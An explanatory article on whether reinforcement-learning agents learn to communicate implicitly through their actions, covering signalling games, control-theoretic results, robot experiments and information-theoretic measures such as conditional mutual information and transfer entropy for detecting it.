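# Implicit Communication Among Reinforcement-Learning Agents: Whether It Emerges and How to Detect It

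## What counts as implicit communication between learning agents?

Agents communicate implicitly when one passes information to another through ordinary actions or their visible effects, with no message channel. A footballer who runs into open space, for example, shows a team-mate where to pass. Artificial agents that learn a task together by trial and error also coordinate without messages, as when simulated pursuers surround a faster target or simulated robots share a narrow tunnel without jamming it. These agents may be informing one another by how they move, or they may be coordinating in some other way that looks the same to an observer. Telling the two apart requires careful definitions.

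### Several learners in one environment

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment. The environment has a state, such as the position and heading of everyone in a chase. At each step the agent chooses an action, the state changes, and the agent may receive a numerical reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

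The usual mathematical model for several agents is a Markov game, in which each agent has its own actions and observations, and the next state depends on all the agents' actions together. The best action for one agent therefore depends on what the others do. Agents also seldom see the whole state. The most obvious thing an agent could usefully communicate is a private observation, which is something it sees and its partner does not. An agent could also usefully communicate its next move, because even when two agents see the same scene, neither knows for certain what the other will do.

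Agents can share rewards or earn them separately. Aina and Ha (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination*, trained simulated robots to carry pellets out through a tunnel, with a reward of 50 for finding a pellet and another 50 for bringing it home. In one setting the whole team shared these rewards, and in the other each robot kept its own. An agent that shares its partner's reward gains when the partner is well informed, but an agent with a separate reward may do better by withholding what it knows.

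Under independent training, each agent updates its own policy from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. That environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too, a problem called non-stationarity. Fully centralised training handles learning and decisions for all agents in one place. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a survey of 29 publications, describes a compromise as the most common approach, in which agents have access to global information during training but each acts alone afterwards. Two policies trained together in this way can be closely adapted to each other even if no information passes between them when they act.

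### Explicit and implicit

Explicit communication uses a channel or a set of symbols that exists only to carry messages. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2022) illustrates the difference this makes with two pursuers and an evader. With explicit communication, a pursuer chooses both a movement and a message, and the message is added to its partner's observation at the next step. Without it, a pursuer chooses only a movement and observes only its own position, its partner's and the evader's, so anything it learns from its partner comes from the partner's position.

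Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, instead distinguish explicit from implicit communication by whether it is deliberate. By their definition, communication is explicit when the sender has the goal of sharing specific information, as when a robot nods in answer to a question or points at an object. It is implicit when the information is inherent in behaviour but nobody deliberately communicates it, as when a person sees from a robot's gaze what it is attending to.

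Their experiment shows why the distinction is useful and why it is hard to apply. People taught a humanoid robot the names of three coloured buttons and then had it switch them on. In one condition, the robot's gaze followed the person's pointing, and it shrugged or looked puzzled when something had gone wrong. In the other, it stared ahead unless it was about to press or point, and it responded only to direct questions. Over 18 recorded sessions, nine in each condition, the task took 101 seconds on average with the extra behaviour and 175 without. When the robot's vision system missed a pointing gesture, the robot did not look at the button, and the person noticed at once. Its gaze therefore gave the person useful information without being a message. But the faster condition also included the shrugs, which are hard to describe as anything but messages, so the time saved cannot be attributed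 to gaze alone. The robot's gaze was also "not deliberate" only in a limited sense, since its designers had programmed it so that people could read it.

Distinguishing explicit from implicit communication by intent is even more of a problem for trained agents because, as Grupen and colleagues point out, it means ascribing human-like mental states to them. Grupen and colleagues took a definition from De Greeff and Nolfi's *Evolution of implicit and explicit communication in a group of mobile robots* (2010), under which an implicit signal is one that an agent's physical position generates as it interacts with its environment. Applying this definition requires no knowledge of the agent's mind.

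A definition based on visible position lets in almost everything. Under it, a pursuer that drifts off course by accident emits "implicit signals" for as long as its partner can see it. The definition also leaves out visible effects other than position, such as a card on the table or a door left open. Defining implicit communication by the absence of a message channel avoids both the need to infer intent and the restriction to position, and anyone can check it by listing an agent's inputs and outputs. Whether the communication is deliberate then becomes a separate question, with its own tests. Gestures are a borderline case. Grupen and colleagues class learned gestures as non-verbal explicit communication, which seems right for a movement whose only effect is to be seen. A movement that also takes the agent somewhere it has reason to go counts as implicit communication.

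Information can also sit in the environment until somebody finds it. Biologists call this stigmergy: an ant leaves a pheromone trail, and other ants change course when they come across it. It is one form of implicit communication, since the trace does the work of a message and neither party needs to be near the other. In the tunnel task, Aina and Ha imitated pheromones with a virtual map over the grid. When a robot moved into a cell, the map recorded what the robot was doing and whether it carried a pellet. The mark of its presence had a strength ρ, which changed at each step by the rule

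ρ(t+1) = (1 − α)ρ(t) + β

where α is the rate of decay and β the reinforcement that recent activity adds. Each robot could read the cells near it. Aina and Ha present this as coordination without explicit communication, and no robot does address another. Yet the map has no purpose except to carry information, and the software writes to it automatically whenever a robot moves. The robots had to learn how to use the traces, but they did not have to discover that leaving traces was worthwhile. A half-dug tunnel that shows the next robot where to dig would be a cleaner case.

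### Cues and signals

Biologists also distinguish signals from cues and coercion, and this distinction may matter more for learning agents than the first. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* (Smit, 2016) gives the evolutionary theorist Scott-Phillips's definition of a signal as an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of that effect, and that works because the response evolved too. An act or structure is a cue if only the response evolved. A predator's height is a cue because other animals benefit from reacting to it, although the predator did not grow tall to inform them. If only the act evolved, it is coercion, as when one animal pushes another out of the way.

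Cues can turn into signals. In the standard story about dogs, bared teeth at first merely came before a bite. Animals that noticed the teeth did better because they could flee or threaten back in time. Once others reacted this way, baring the teeth itself changed their behaviour, and selection turned it into a threat display. Smit adds that such a system lasts only while both sides benefit. If a dog that never meant to bite could win every contest by showing its teeth, receivers that ignored teeth would soon do better. Agents that share a reward don't have this problem, which is one reason most attempts to find signalling begin with them.

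The distinction between cues and signals carries over to trained agents if reward takes the place of natural selection. A cue is something an agent does for reasons other than its effect on an observer, but which still gives the observer information. A signal is an action that training has favoured at least partly because of its effect on an observer, where that effect depends on what the observer perceives. Shoving a partner aside is therefore not a signal, even if it earns reward. Neither definition requires intention or a theory of other minds. Both depend on the history of training and not on how the action looks, so the same swerve can be a cue in one pair of agents and a signal in another. Much of the literature on learning agents uses "signal" more loosely. The "implicit signals" of Grupen and colleagues, for instance, include cues.

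Wittner's survey mentions a related difficulty for the agents themselves. A receiver has to learn which changes in its surroundings another agent made in order to be noticed and which are only side effects of an agent doing its task.

### Four explanations for one pincer movement

Suppose two pursuers, trained together, reliably close in on a fleeing target from opposite sides. At least four things could produce this behavior.

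Two pursuers may coordinate through fixed roles. One always goes left and the other always goes right because their policies happened to settle that way in training, and they would do the same if neither could see the other. Grupen's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, describes pursuers whose learned strategy pushed the captures towards one member of the team. A fixed division of labour would produce that kind of imbalance, though other arrangements could too.

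The pursuers may instead be reacting to a common cause. If the target veers north and both pursuers turn north to follow it, their movements match even though neither has paid attention to the other. This is always possible in a chase, because each pursuer has to watch the target.

The third explanation is that one pursuer reads the other's cues. The first pursuer goes left because that is the shortest way to the target, and the second sees this and goes right to cut off the escape. Information has passed between them, but the first pursuer would have moved the same way with no partner watching.

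To count as signalling, the first pursuer's swing to the left must also be earlier or wider than the chase requires, and it must have become so because such swings led the partner to take the other flank in training, which led to more captures. The exaggerated swing would not have developed if the partner had not reacted to it during training.

Only cue-reading and signalling pass information between agents during the chase, so only they count as implicit communication. All four can occur together. For example, a team may have rough roles from training, follow the target's turns, and adjust to one another at the end. The published pursuit experiments have to account for this mixture.

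An early evolutionary robotics study shows how much it takes to rule out the alternatives. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn (2001) used simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning, to produce controllers for pairs of small wheeled robots. Each pair had ten seconds to travel 25 centimetres together without colliding or losing each other, and the robots had only proximity sensors with a range of just under 5 centimetres. Evolution found a solution in 27 of 30 runs, and in every solution one robot led and the other followed.

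In the run that Quinn analyzed, both robots began by turning on the spot. The first to face its partner moved very close and rocked back and forth. The partner, still turning, responded by reversing away and so became the leader. Fixed roles cannot explain this, because both robots ran the same controller and either could end up in front. Nor were they both reacting to prey, because the arena was empty. Quinn found that a robot backed off when a particular sensor stayed saturated for three consecutive time steps. Around generation 110, well before there was any signal, some robots had begun to back out of deadlocks caused by their collision avoidance. The approach that later triggered this response could therefore build on an existing reaction, much as the dog's threat display did.

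*The origins of communication revisited* provides about the best evidence available from a small system. It took up a similar task with a completely different agent architecture. Similar behaviours appeared, but it was unclear whether they were genuinely communicative. The researchers then added perceptual noise and internal state to encourage a proper signal to form, but the results were inconclusive.

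### The two-door game

A much smaller game removes most of what makes a chase hard to interpret. A prize worth 1 to each of two agents is equally likely to be behind the left or the right door. The first agent sees where the prize is, then takes one step, either left, with no penalty, or right, with a penalty of c. The second agent sees only that step and opens one door, which ends the game. Both agents get the prize only if it is behind that door.

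The step is an ordinary movement that does not move the prize or block a door. The agents have no message channel, so anything the second agent learns from the step is implicit communication. The cost c represents the effort or time that an informative movement takes in a real task.

The second agent cannot see the prize, so the prize cannot influence both agents directly, as a target does in a chase. If the second agent's choice of door tracks the prize, the information came through the first agent's step. A step to the right could mean either the right-hand door or the left-hand one, and either rule works as long as both agents follow it. A shared but arbitrary rule like this, which gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, is a convention.

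### Mutual information

Researchers mostly use mutual information to measure how much one agent's behaviour reveals. It is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If someone tosses a fair coin out of sight, the uncertainty about how it fell is one bit, the amount that one yes-or-no question would settle. A witness who always reports the result truthfully removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between report and coin is one bit. The result of an unrelated toss removes none, so its mutual information with the coin is zero. If the witness is wrong at random one time in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. A witness who always lies still gives one full bit, because anyone who knows the habit can reverse the report.

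If two truthful witnesses see the same fair coin flip and then write down the result in separate rooms, their notes will always agree. The mutual information between the notes is one bit, although neither witness told the other anything.

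## When does signalling through actions pay, and can learning find it?

In the two-door game, the second agent lacks exactly one bit, the side on which the prize lies. Call this agent the receiver and the agent that sees the prize the sender, and suppose that they share every reward and penalty. If the sender always takes the free step left, the receiver can only guess, and the pair earns 0.5 on average. If the sender steps towards the prize and the receiver opens the door on that side, they find it every time. Half the time, though, the sender has to step right and pay c, so the pair earns 1 − c/2. Signalling therefore pays when

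1 − c/2 > 0.5, or c < 1.

With a penalty of 0.4, for example, the signal raises the pair's average from 0.5 to 0.8.

The gain also depends on how well the receiver could guess without a signal. Suppose the prize is behind the less likely door with probability q. A receiver that always opens the likelier door earns 1 − q on average. If the sender signals the likelier door with the free step and the other door with the penalized step, the average rises to 1 − cq. The gain, q(1 − c), is positive whenever c is below 1, but if the prize is behind the same door nine times in ten, a penalty of 0.4 leaves a gain of only 0.06.

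The step is less useful if the receiver sometimes misreads it. Suppose the odds are even again and the receiver confuses left and right with probability e. The pair then finds the prize with probability 1 − e, and signalling is worthwhile only if the penalty c is less than 1 − 2e. If the receiver misreads one step in ten, the limit on the penalty falls from 1 to 0.8.

Separate rewards can prevent signalling that would help the pair. Suppose each agent earns 1 when the receiver finds the prize, but only the sender receives the penalty c for stepping right. Signalling changes their average combined reward from 1 to 2 − c/2, so it helps the pair if c is below 2. But when the prize is on the right, the sender gets 1 − c by stepping right and nothing by stepping left, so it will signal only if c is below 1. If the sender instead gained from the receiver's mistakes, it would do best to mislead,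 and the receiver would do best to ignore the step.

The same conditions apply outside this game. The sender must have information that would change what the receiver does. The receiver must be able to see the action, or its effect, clearly enough. The sender must gain when the receiver is well informed, and must gain more than it loses by taking the action.

### Actions that steer and inform

Control engineers study the same trade-off with continuous movements. In Hans Witsenhausen's 1968 problem, two controllers try to bring a system's state, a single number, to zero. The first controller sees the state exactly but incurs a penalty proportional to the square of each push. The second pushes without penalty but sees the state only with random noise added. If one controller had all the information, the best rule would be linear, with each push a fixed multiple of the reading. Witsenhausen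 showed that with two controllers a nonlinear rule can beat every linear one, and nobody has yet found the best rule.

Rounding is a nonlinear rule that works well. If the noise shifts the second controller's reading by a unit or two, the first controller can push the state to the nearest multiple of ten. The second then rounds its reading the same way and cancels the state exactly. The first push may not bring the state closer to zero, but it is worthwhile because it lets the second controller work out where the state is. Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, report that rounding, combined with linear rules, always comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible cost.

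They use "implicit communication" to cover both passing information through actions and any message whose content the controllers can alter before communicating it. Witsenhausen's problem involves both, because the push that makes the state readable also changes the state.

Grover and Sahai interpret a result by Ho and Chang as showing that connecting the two controllers with a wire makes implicit communication pointless only if the wire is noiseless, has unlimited capacity and delivers information faster than the system itself does. Real wires don't meet these conditions. When both the wire and the implicit channel are noisy and effort is penalized equally on each, implicit communication can outperform various explicit designs by an arbitrarily large factor, because the first controller can simplify the state before the second has to read it. If a limited wire is also available, it is best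 used to send the finer digits of the state that noise has corrupted, since the second controller's reading already gives the rough value.

Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *The Control Plant as A Communication Channel*, analyse a problem closer to the two-door game. A leader and a follower jointly push a system towards a target. Both see the system's state at every step, but only the leader knows the target. In their scheme, both agents steer towards the follower's current estimate of the target, and the leader adds an extra push that encodes the error in that estimate. The follower knows how the system would have moved without the extra push, so it subtracts that movement from what it sees. This leaves the extra push plus noise, which the follower uses to correct its estimate. The leader then encodes the remaining error.

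To do this, the leader has to steer towards an estimate that it knows to be wrong, and the extra push disturbs the system. A stronger push is easier to read but disturbs the system more, so Chen and Gündüz choose its strength at each step to minimise the total cost. They prove that the follower's error shrinks towards zero as long as the leader keeps signalling. If the leader can push in only some directions, it has to send the components of the target in turn. In their simulations, the total cost came close to the lowest that agents with an explicit channel could achieve. However, the agents did not have to discover any of this, because their designers gave both of them the code in advance.

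### Trading reward for bits

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025) give a general way to measure how much reward an agent gives up to send such signals. They treat the agent's whole decision process as a communication channel, with its action as the input and the next state as the output. The receiver sees the states but not the actions, so any randomness in how the environment responds acts as noise.

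The capacity of a channel is the highest rate, in bits per step, at which a sender can transmit with an error probability that vanishes as the sequence gets longer. For this channel, Wu and colleagues prove that it equals

C = max I(X; S⁺ | S),

where S is the current state, X the action and S⁺ the next state, and the maximum is over the agent's policies. The quantity I is the mutual information between the action and the next state for an observer who already knows the current state, averaged over the states that the policy visits. Two actions that always lead to the same next state cannot carry different messages. Nor can an agent send a message if its policy allows only one action in each state, because its behaviour is then the same whatever the message. More surprisingly, the agent does not need to take its history into account to reach capacity. A policy that looks only at the current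 state and chooses at random with the right probabilities is enough.

The agent usually also has a task, and the actions that carry the most information seldom earn the most reward. Wu and colleagues therefore compute C(V), the capacity that remains when the average reward must be at least V. They prove that C(V) is concave, so each further unit of reward the agent gives up adds no more bits of capacity than the one before.

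In the two-door game, for example, the sender could repeat its step many times and the receiver could decode the whole sequence together. A sender that steps right half the time can then transmit one bit per step at an average penalty of 0.5c. A sender that steps right only 11 per cent of the time can still transmit about half a bit per step, at an average penalty of 0.11c, which is little more than a fifth as large. The sender can't reduce the penalty this way in a single round, because it has only one step in which to convey one bit.

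Capacity is a limit for very long sequences and does not provide a usable code. To find one, Wu and colleagues built Act2Comm, which starts from a policy that earns an acceptable reward and trains a neural network, the encoder, to embed messages in the policy's actions. A second network, the decoder, is trained to recover each message from the states. The training objective adds the decoding error to a weighted penalty for departing from the original policy. The effect of a change in the actions on decoding can't be calculated through the environment in the usual way, so a third network estimates it. The encoder and decoder are trained alternately.

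In Lucky Wheel, a game with three states and two actions, a heavy weight on the original policy made the agent copy it exactly. The receiver then got half the bits wrong, no better than guessing. Catch the Ball has 27 states and three actions, and the highest reward in its noiseless version was 1.66. There, Act2Comm sent one bit every five steps without error while earning 1.5, about 10 per cent below the maximum. Allowing one wrong bit in 10,000 raised the reward to 1.6. When the environment responded partly at random, the agent had to send bits more slowly to keep the same reliability and reward.

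Networks can therefore learn to communicate through actions with a modest loss in task performance. But the messages were random bits unrelated to the task, so the experiments did not measure how much useful messages might improve performance. The training objective also rewarded successful decoding directly, whereas agents that learn from the task reward alone have to discover both the signal and how to use it.

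### Why learners can miss a profitable signal

The average reward in the two-door game shows what makes this discovery hard. Let S now stand for how much more often the sender steps right when the prize is on the right than when it is on the left. Let L be how much more often the receiver opens the right-hand door after a step to the right than after a step to the left. If R is the overall share of steps to the right, the pair's average reward is

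½ + ½ · S · L − c · R.

A pair that signals perfectly has S = 1, L = 1 and R = ½, which gives 1 − c/2 as before. Untrained agents that act at random have S and L near zero. Because S and L are multiplied, raising one doesn't increase the reward while the other is zero. Only reducing R increases the reward immediately, so the sender first learns to stop stepping right.

This reverses only if the receiver already responds to the step. When the prize is on the right, stepping right instead of left raises the chance of finding it by L but incurs a penalty c, so the sender gains only if L exceeds c. With a penalty of 0.4, the receiver must open the right-hand door over 40 percentage points more often after a step right than after a step left for the sender to gain. But the receiver gains nothing by responding until S is above zero. Random differences between untrained agents can start the process,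 but a higher penalty requires larger differences.

Exploration makes signalling harder to learn. Learning agents take some random actions to find out what they lead to. If the receiver opens a door at random 20 per cent of the time, L cannot exceed 0.8, so a sender that faces a penalty of 0.9 will lose reward by signalling throughout training, even though the same signal would increase its reward under the finished policies. The sender's own random steps also make S smaller, so the receiver has a weaker pattern to learn from.

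Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, described this joint exploration problem for explicit channels, where sending a message carries no penalty. They pointed out that when a task has a single best policy without communication, a slight regularity in the messages won't draw the agents into communicating, because the receiver does best to ignore it. Suppose the prize is behind the left-hand door 70 per cent of the time. The receiver should open that door unless the message makes the right-hand one more likely than not, which requires the sender to use the message more than 2.3 times as often when the prize is on the right as when it is on the left.

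They also noted that a common remedy for poor exploration, a training bonus for unpredictable behaviour, does harm here. The bonus keeps an agent from settling on one action too early, but when it applies to messages it pushes the sender towards noise. In their experience, agents often failed to use the channel at all, but those that began to use it meaningfully went on to find at least a locally optimal code. They therefore added training terms that favour informative messages and responsive receivers.

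Implicit communication has one advantage over a free channel because an agent's ordinary behaviour may already be informative. If stepping towards the prize saved the sender a little effort, S would be positive from the start. The receiver could learn to follow this cue, L would rise, and the sender would then gain by making its steps clearer. The receiver's response can also come first, as with Quinn's evolved robots, which were backing out of deadlocks before any of them signalled. The two-door game gives the agents neither an informative cue nor an existing response to start from.

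Independent learners face another difficulty besides non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant outcome, roughly the safest choice for an agent unsure of its partner, even if another outcome would give both agents a higher reward. In the two-door game, the receiver risks nothing by following a meaningless step, because guessing would be no better. But if opening the wrong door brought a heavy penalty and the receiver could decline to open either, the pair might well settle on the receiver opening neither.

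Planning for both agents at once avoids this waiting game but can take a great deal of computation. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams whose members decide which observations to share. When that decision can depend on private information, it can itself convey information, which gives the agents an incentive to signal through it. Liu and colleagues prove that finding the best joint strategy is then NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time. If the decision depends only on what all the agents already know, and some further conditions hold, much faster algorithms exist for several classes of problem. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a game with two doors is easy to solve on paper. But in larger tasks, even a planner with a complete model of the environment may fail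 to find the best signal.

### Robots with a shared load

How much agents need a signal also depends on what they can learn from the physical world. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, September 2026) tested this with pairs of simulated robots in three arenas. In each arena, one robot saw a hidden variable with four equally likely values, such as the location of a goal, and its partner had to act on that value.

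In the uncoupled arena, an aerial observer saw which of four sectors held the goal, and a ground vehicle, which it could not touch, had to drive there. In the partially coupled arena, two arms gripped a bar, held only by friction, and had to carry it to a target that one of them could not see. In the rigidly coupled arena, two humanoids carried a box by fixed handles, so any movement by one pulled on the other.

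Chauhan and Bera compared silence with three explicit channels. In the engineered channel, a fixed rule sent one of four symbols to name the hidden value, so only the receiver had to learn. In the learned channel, the sender also had four symbols but had to learn how to use them. Both channels carried exactly 2 bits per decision, enough to distinguish four values, so capacity could not explain any difference between their results. The third channel was not limited to 2 bits. The table gives mean success rates over 25 training runs with different random seeds.

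| Arena | Silence | Learned, 2 bits | Engineered, 2 bits | No 2-bit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncoupled | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Partially coupled | 0.494 | 0.562 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Rigidly coupled | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the uncoupled arena, the success rate of zero under silence exaggerates the value of a message, because the silent vehicle had learned to stand still. A scripted vehicle that drove to one of the sectors had a success rate of 0.242. Even so, every kind of channel clearly helped in that arena, while none made a measurable difference to the humanoids.

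Chauhan and Bera attribute the humanoids' success without messages to proprioception, a robot's sense of its own joints and limbs. When the informed humanoid pulls the box towards the target, its partner can feel the direction. That would be implicit communication, but the pull may be only a cue rather than a signal, because the informed humanoid has to pull that way to do the task. The informed humanoid may even simply drag its partner along, with little information passing between them. A high success rate without messages is consistent with all of these cases.

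In the partially coupled arena, two arms hold one bar. Each arm would normally see where the bar is going and could follow it without any message, so Chauhan and Bera hid the bar's position, speed and tilt, and the partner's hand, from one arm. That arm could still sense its own joints and a clock, and the bodies, task and reward stayed the same. Hiding the bar is a good way to test whether a visible object takes the place of a message, but the test is incomplete because they never measured success with the bar visible. Their results only allow a comparison between arenas that differ in their robots and tasks as well as in coupling.

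Silent pairs of arms succeeded about half the time even with the bar hidden, twice the rate expected from guessing among four targets. The informed arm may have steered while the restricted arm held on, or the restricted arm may have sensed some of the motion through its own joints. Only the second explanation would involve communication.

The same arena produced the largest gap between the engineered and learned channels, 0.374 ± 0.125 (95 per cent interval). The learned channel's advantage over silence was 0.068 ± 0.163, which is compatible with no advantage. Most runs fell into either a successful cluster or a failed one, and learning to communicate moved only a few more into the successful cluster. However, RIAL, another published learning method, reached 0.691 with the same 2 bits, which was significantly better than silence but still far below the engineered channel.

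To find out what had gone wrong, Chauhan and Bera gave the learned channel a warm start. They took the final networks from a run with the engineered channel, in which the receiver already acted on a four-symbol code, and trained a new sender with them. Success rose from 0.562 to 0.857, with 16 of the 25 runs improving, two getting worse and seven staying the same. Two bits were therefore enough for a learned code to do well, and the code lasted once the pair had it. Chauhan and Bera conclude that reinforcement learning had failed to discover a code, as the joint exploration account predicts.

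Besides a receiver that listens, the warm start gave both arms their skill at moving the bar and the network that had learned to estimate future reward. The arms then trained for 15 million steps on top of the 15 million behind the inherited networks. Chauhan and Bera acknowledge that these advantages inflate the improvement. Giving the same extra training to a pair that had learned in silence would help separate the effect of a prepared receiver from the effect of practice. Longer training might also help the cold-started pairs. In one case, a learned channel that looked like a failure at 0.38 had reached 0.98 by 13 million steps, and nobody has yet run the partially coupled arena from a cold start for longer than the standard 15 million.

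## What do statistical measures of coordination detect, and what do they miss?

Chauhan and Bera's humanoids carried their box to the target without messages, but we can't tell from their success rate whether one had learned anything from the other. To find out more, researchers can record what each agent observes and does over many episodes and calculate how strongly one agent's behaviour depends on another's. The simplest calculations need only a log of behaviour, so they work even when nobody can inspect the agents' networks. However, they can give a high score to two agents that ignore each other and a score of zero to two that communicate perfectly.

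### Positive signalling and positive listening

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguished signalling from listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows positive listening if some message from another agent makes it behave differently than it would after an empty message. They had explicit channels in mind, but the definitions also work for implicit communication if a visible action replaces the message.

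"Signalling" is used loosely here to include cues such as a pursuer's shortest path to its target. Positive signalling does not guarantee communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) points out that the receiver could be ignoring the messages, however informative they are.

Lowe and colleagues concede that most agents able to communicate will meet both definitions to some degree. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, therefore added stricter versions. A message signals a particular part of the sender's history only if that part still helps to predict the message once the rest of the history is known. A receiver listens with sensitivity s if at least s other messages would have led it to act differently. This second definition suits implicit communication better than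 the original, which compares a message with an empty one. An agent with a body cannot send an empty message, because even a pursuer that stands still is doing something its partner can see. Comparing one action with another avoids having to decide which action counts as silence.

### Mutual information between messages and actions

Most of the measures are versions of mutual information, which for two variables X and Y is

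I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

The sum runs over every pair of values, and p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together. If X and Y are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x) p(y), so every logarithm is zero. Swapping X and Y gives the same result, so the formula does not show which variable influences the other. Whether it measures signalling, listening or neither depends on which variables a researcher chooses for X and Y.

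Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both versions can detect only signalling, because neither includes the partner's behaviour. They also miss any message about something other than the sender's next action, such as an object that only the sender can see.

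Agents without a communication channel send no messages, so the nearest equivalent to a message-based measure is the mutual information between an early movement and a later one, or between a movement and a private observation. This will almost always be high. A robot that has begun to turn left, for example, will probably be further to the left a moment later, even if no other agent observes it.

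Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one agent's message or action at time t and another agent's action at time t + 1:

I(Mₜ; Bₜ₊₁) or I(Aₜ; Bₜ₊₁),

where M is the first agent's message, A its action and B the second agent's action. Researchers use it as a measure of listening. Jaques and colleagues averaged over all the steps of an episode and then took the highest value for any pair of agents. Their games had five agents and so 20 ordered pairs, and the highest of 20 estimates will usually be above the average by chance alone.

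### Three versions of the two-door game

The two-door game shows how instantaneous coordination can fail as a measure. Let A be the sender's step and B the door the receiver opens, and suppose the prize is equally likely to be on either side.

In the signalling pair, the sender steps towards the prize and the receiver, which cannot see the prize, opens the door on that side. Half the rounds are left-left and half are right-right, so the mutual information is

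I(A; B) = ½ log₂ (½ / ¼) + ½ log₂ (½ / ¼) = 1 bit.

In the independent pair, both agents see the prize. The sender steps towards it, and the receiver opens the correct door without looking at the step. The log of steps and doors is the same as before, so steps and doors still share 1 bit of mutual information, although the agents have not communicated.

In the public-rule pair, only the sender sees the prize, but both agents see a coin toss before each round. After heads, the receiver must open the door that the step indicates, and after tails it must open the other one. The sender steps away from the prize after tails to compensate, so the pair always finds the prize. Over many rounds, all four combinations of step and door are equally common, so I(A; B) is 0 even though the receiver relies on the step every time. The mutual information between the step and the prize is also 0 across both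 coin results, so a simple measure of signalling misses the communication too.

Lowe and colleagues give a similar example in which the rewards for each combination of actions change at random every round. One agent truthfully announces its action, and the other chooses the best reply. Because the best reply depends on that round's rewards, the second agent takes each action equally often whatever the announcement, so instantaneous coordination is zero. Lowe and colleagues conclude that the measure can miss listening. They still treat a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening, but the independent pair is a counterexample to that claim.

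Conditional mutual information corrects both errors. It is

I(A; B | O) = Σ p(a, b, o) log₂ [ p(a, b | o) / (p(a | o) p(b | o)) ],

which amounts to sorting the rounds by the value of O, calculating the mutual information within each group, and averaging the results by group size. To measure listening, O should be everything the receiver observes apart from the sender's step. That is nothing at all for the signalling pair, the prize for the independent pair and the coin toss for the public-rule pair.

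| Pair | I(A; B) | Given what the receiver observes | Given the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Independent | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Public rule | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

The middle column is right for all three pairs. When the rounds are grouped by prize location, the independent pair's step never varies within a group, so it cannot predict anything. For the public-rule pair, step and door always match after heads and always differ after tails, which gives 1 bit within each group.

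The last column gives the result of conditioning on the full state, including the prize. In the signalling pair, the prize determines the step. Among rounds with the prize on the left, every step is to the left and every receiver opens the left-hand door, so there is no variation left to measure and the result is zero. Conditioning on the prize holds fixed the information that the receiver had to learn from the signal. If the sender stepped the wrong way one time in ten, the result would rise to 0.47 bits, because the receiver follows the sender's mistakes. It falls back to zero as those mistakes become rarer.

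Choosing O is harder in a longer task. In a chase, a pursuer's observation normally includes its partner's position, so conditioning on the whole observation would remove what the analyst wants to test. The analyst also has to include the receiver's memory, because something both agents saw several steps ago could make their actions match. Jaques and colleagues did this by conditioning on both the agent's view and the internal state of its network. But a receiver may remember what its partner did earlier, and conditioning on that memory hides communication that has already happened.

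A crude record of the receiver's observation can make the conditional measure positive when it should be zero. If the log for the independent pair gives the wrong prize location in one round out of ten, the measure comes out at 0.47 bits. Sorting a target's position into a few large regions can have the same effect, since two pursuers may both be reacting to where the target is within a region.

Even with a perfect record, we could not tell from the signalling pair's value of 1 bit whether the step was a cue or a signal, because a log of the trained agents does not cover their training.

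### Transfer entropy

Tasks that unfold over time allow researchers to use the order of events. Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, introduced transfer entropy, which measures how much one process's past improves the prediction of another's next state when the second process's own past is already known. With only one step of history, the transfer entropy from A to B is

T(A→B) = Σ p(bₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ) log₂ [ p(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ, aₜ) / p(bₜ₊₁ | bₜ) ].

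*Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the transfer entropy from A to B, T(A→B), is the conditional mutual information I(Bₜ₊₁; Aₜ | Bₜ). The measure is directional, because T(A→B) and T(B→A) can differ. It can be evidence that B is listening to A, but only if no common cause drives both.

Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated chain of numbers in which each number influenced only the next one along. At one strength of influence, the chain settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps. Neighbouring numbers then shared 1 bit of mutual information, but transfer entropy was correctly zero because the chain was producing no new information to pass on. Two agents that patrol in time with each other because of fixed roles would give the same result. A follower that copied a perfectly regular leader would also give this result, because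 the follower's own past would be enough to predict its next move.

Transfer entropy doesn't help with the two-door game. Each round has a new prize, so the receiver's earlier choices don't predict its next one, and conditioning on them leaves the results unchanged at 1 bit for the signalling pair, 1 for the independent pair and 0 for the public-rule pair. Schreiber suggested also conditioning on any known common cause where practical. He found a stronger flow of information from heart rate to breathing than the reverse in a patient with sleep apnoea, but acknowledged that both could be responding to an external trigger.

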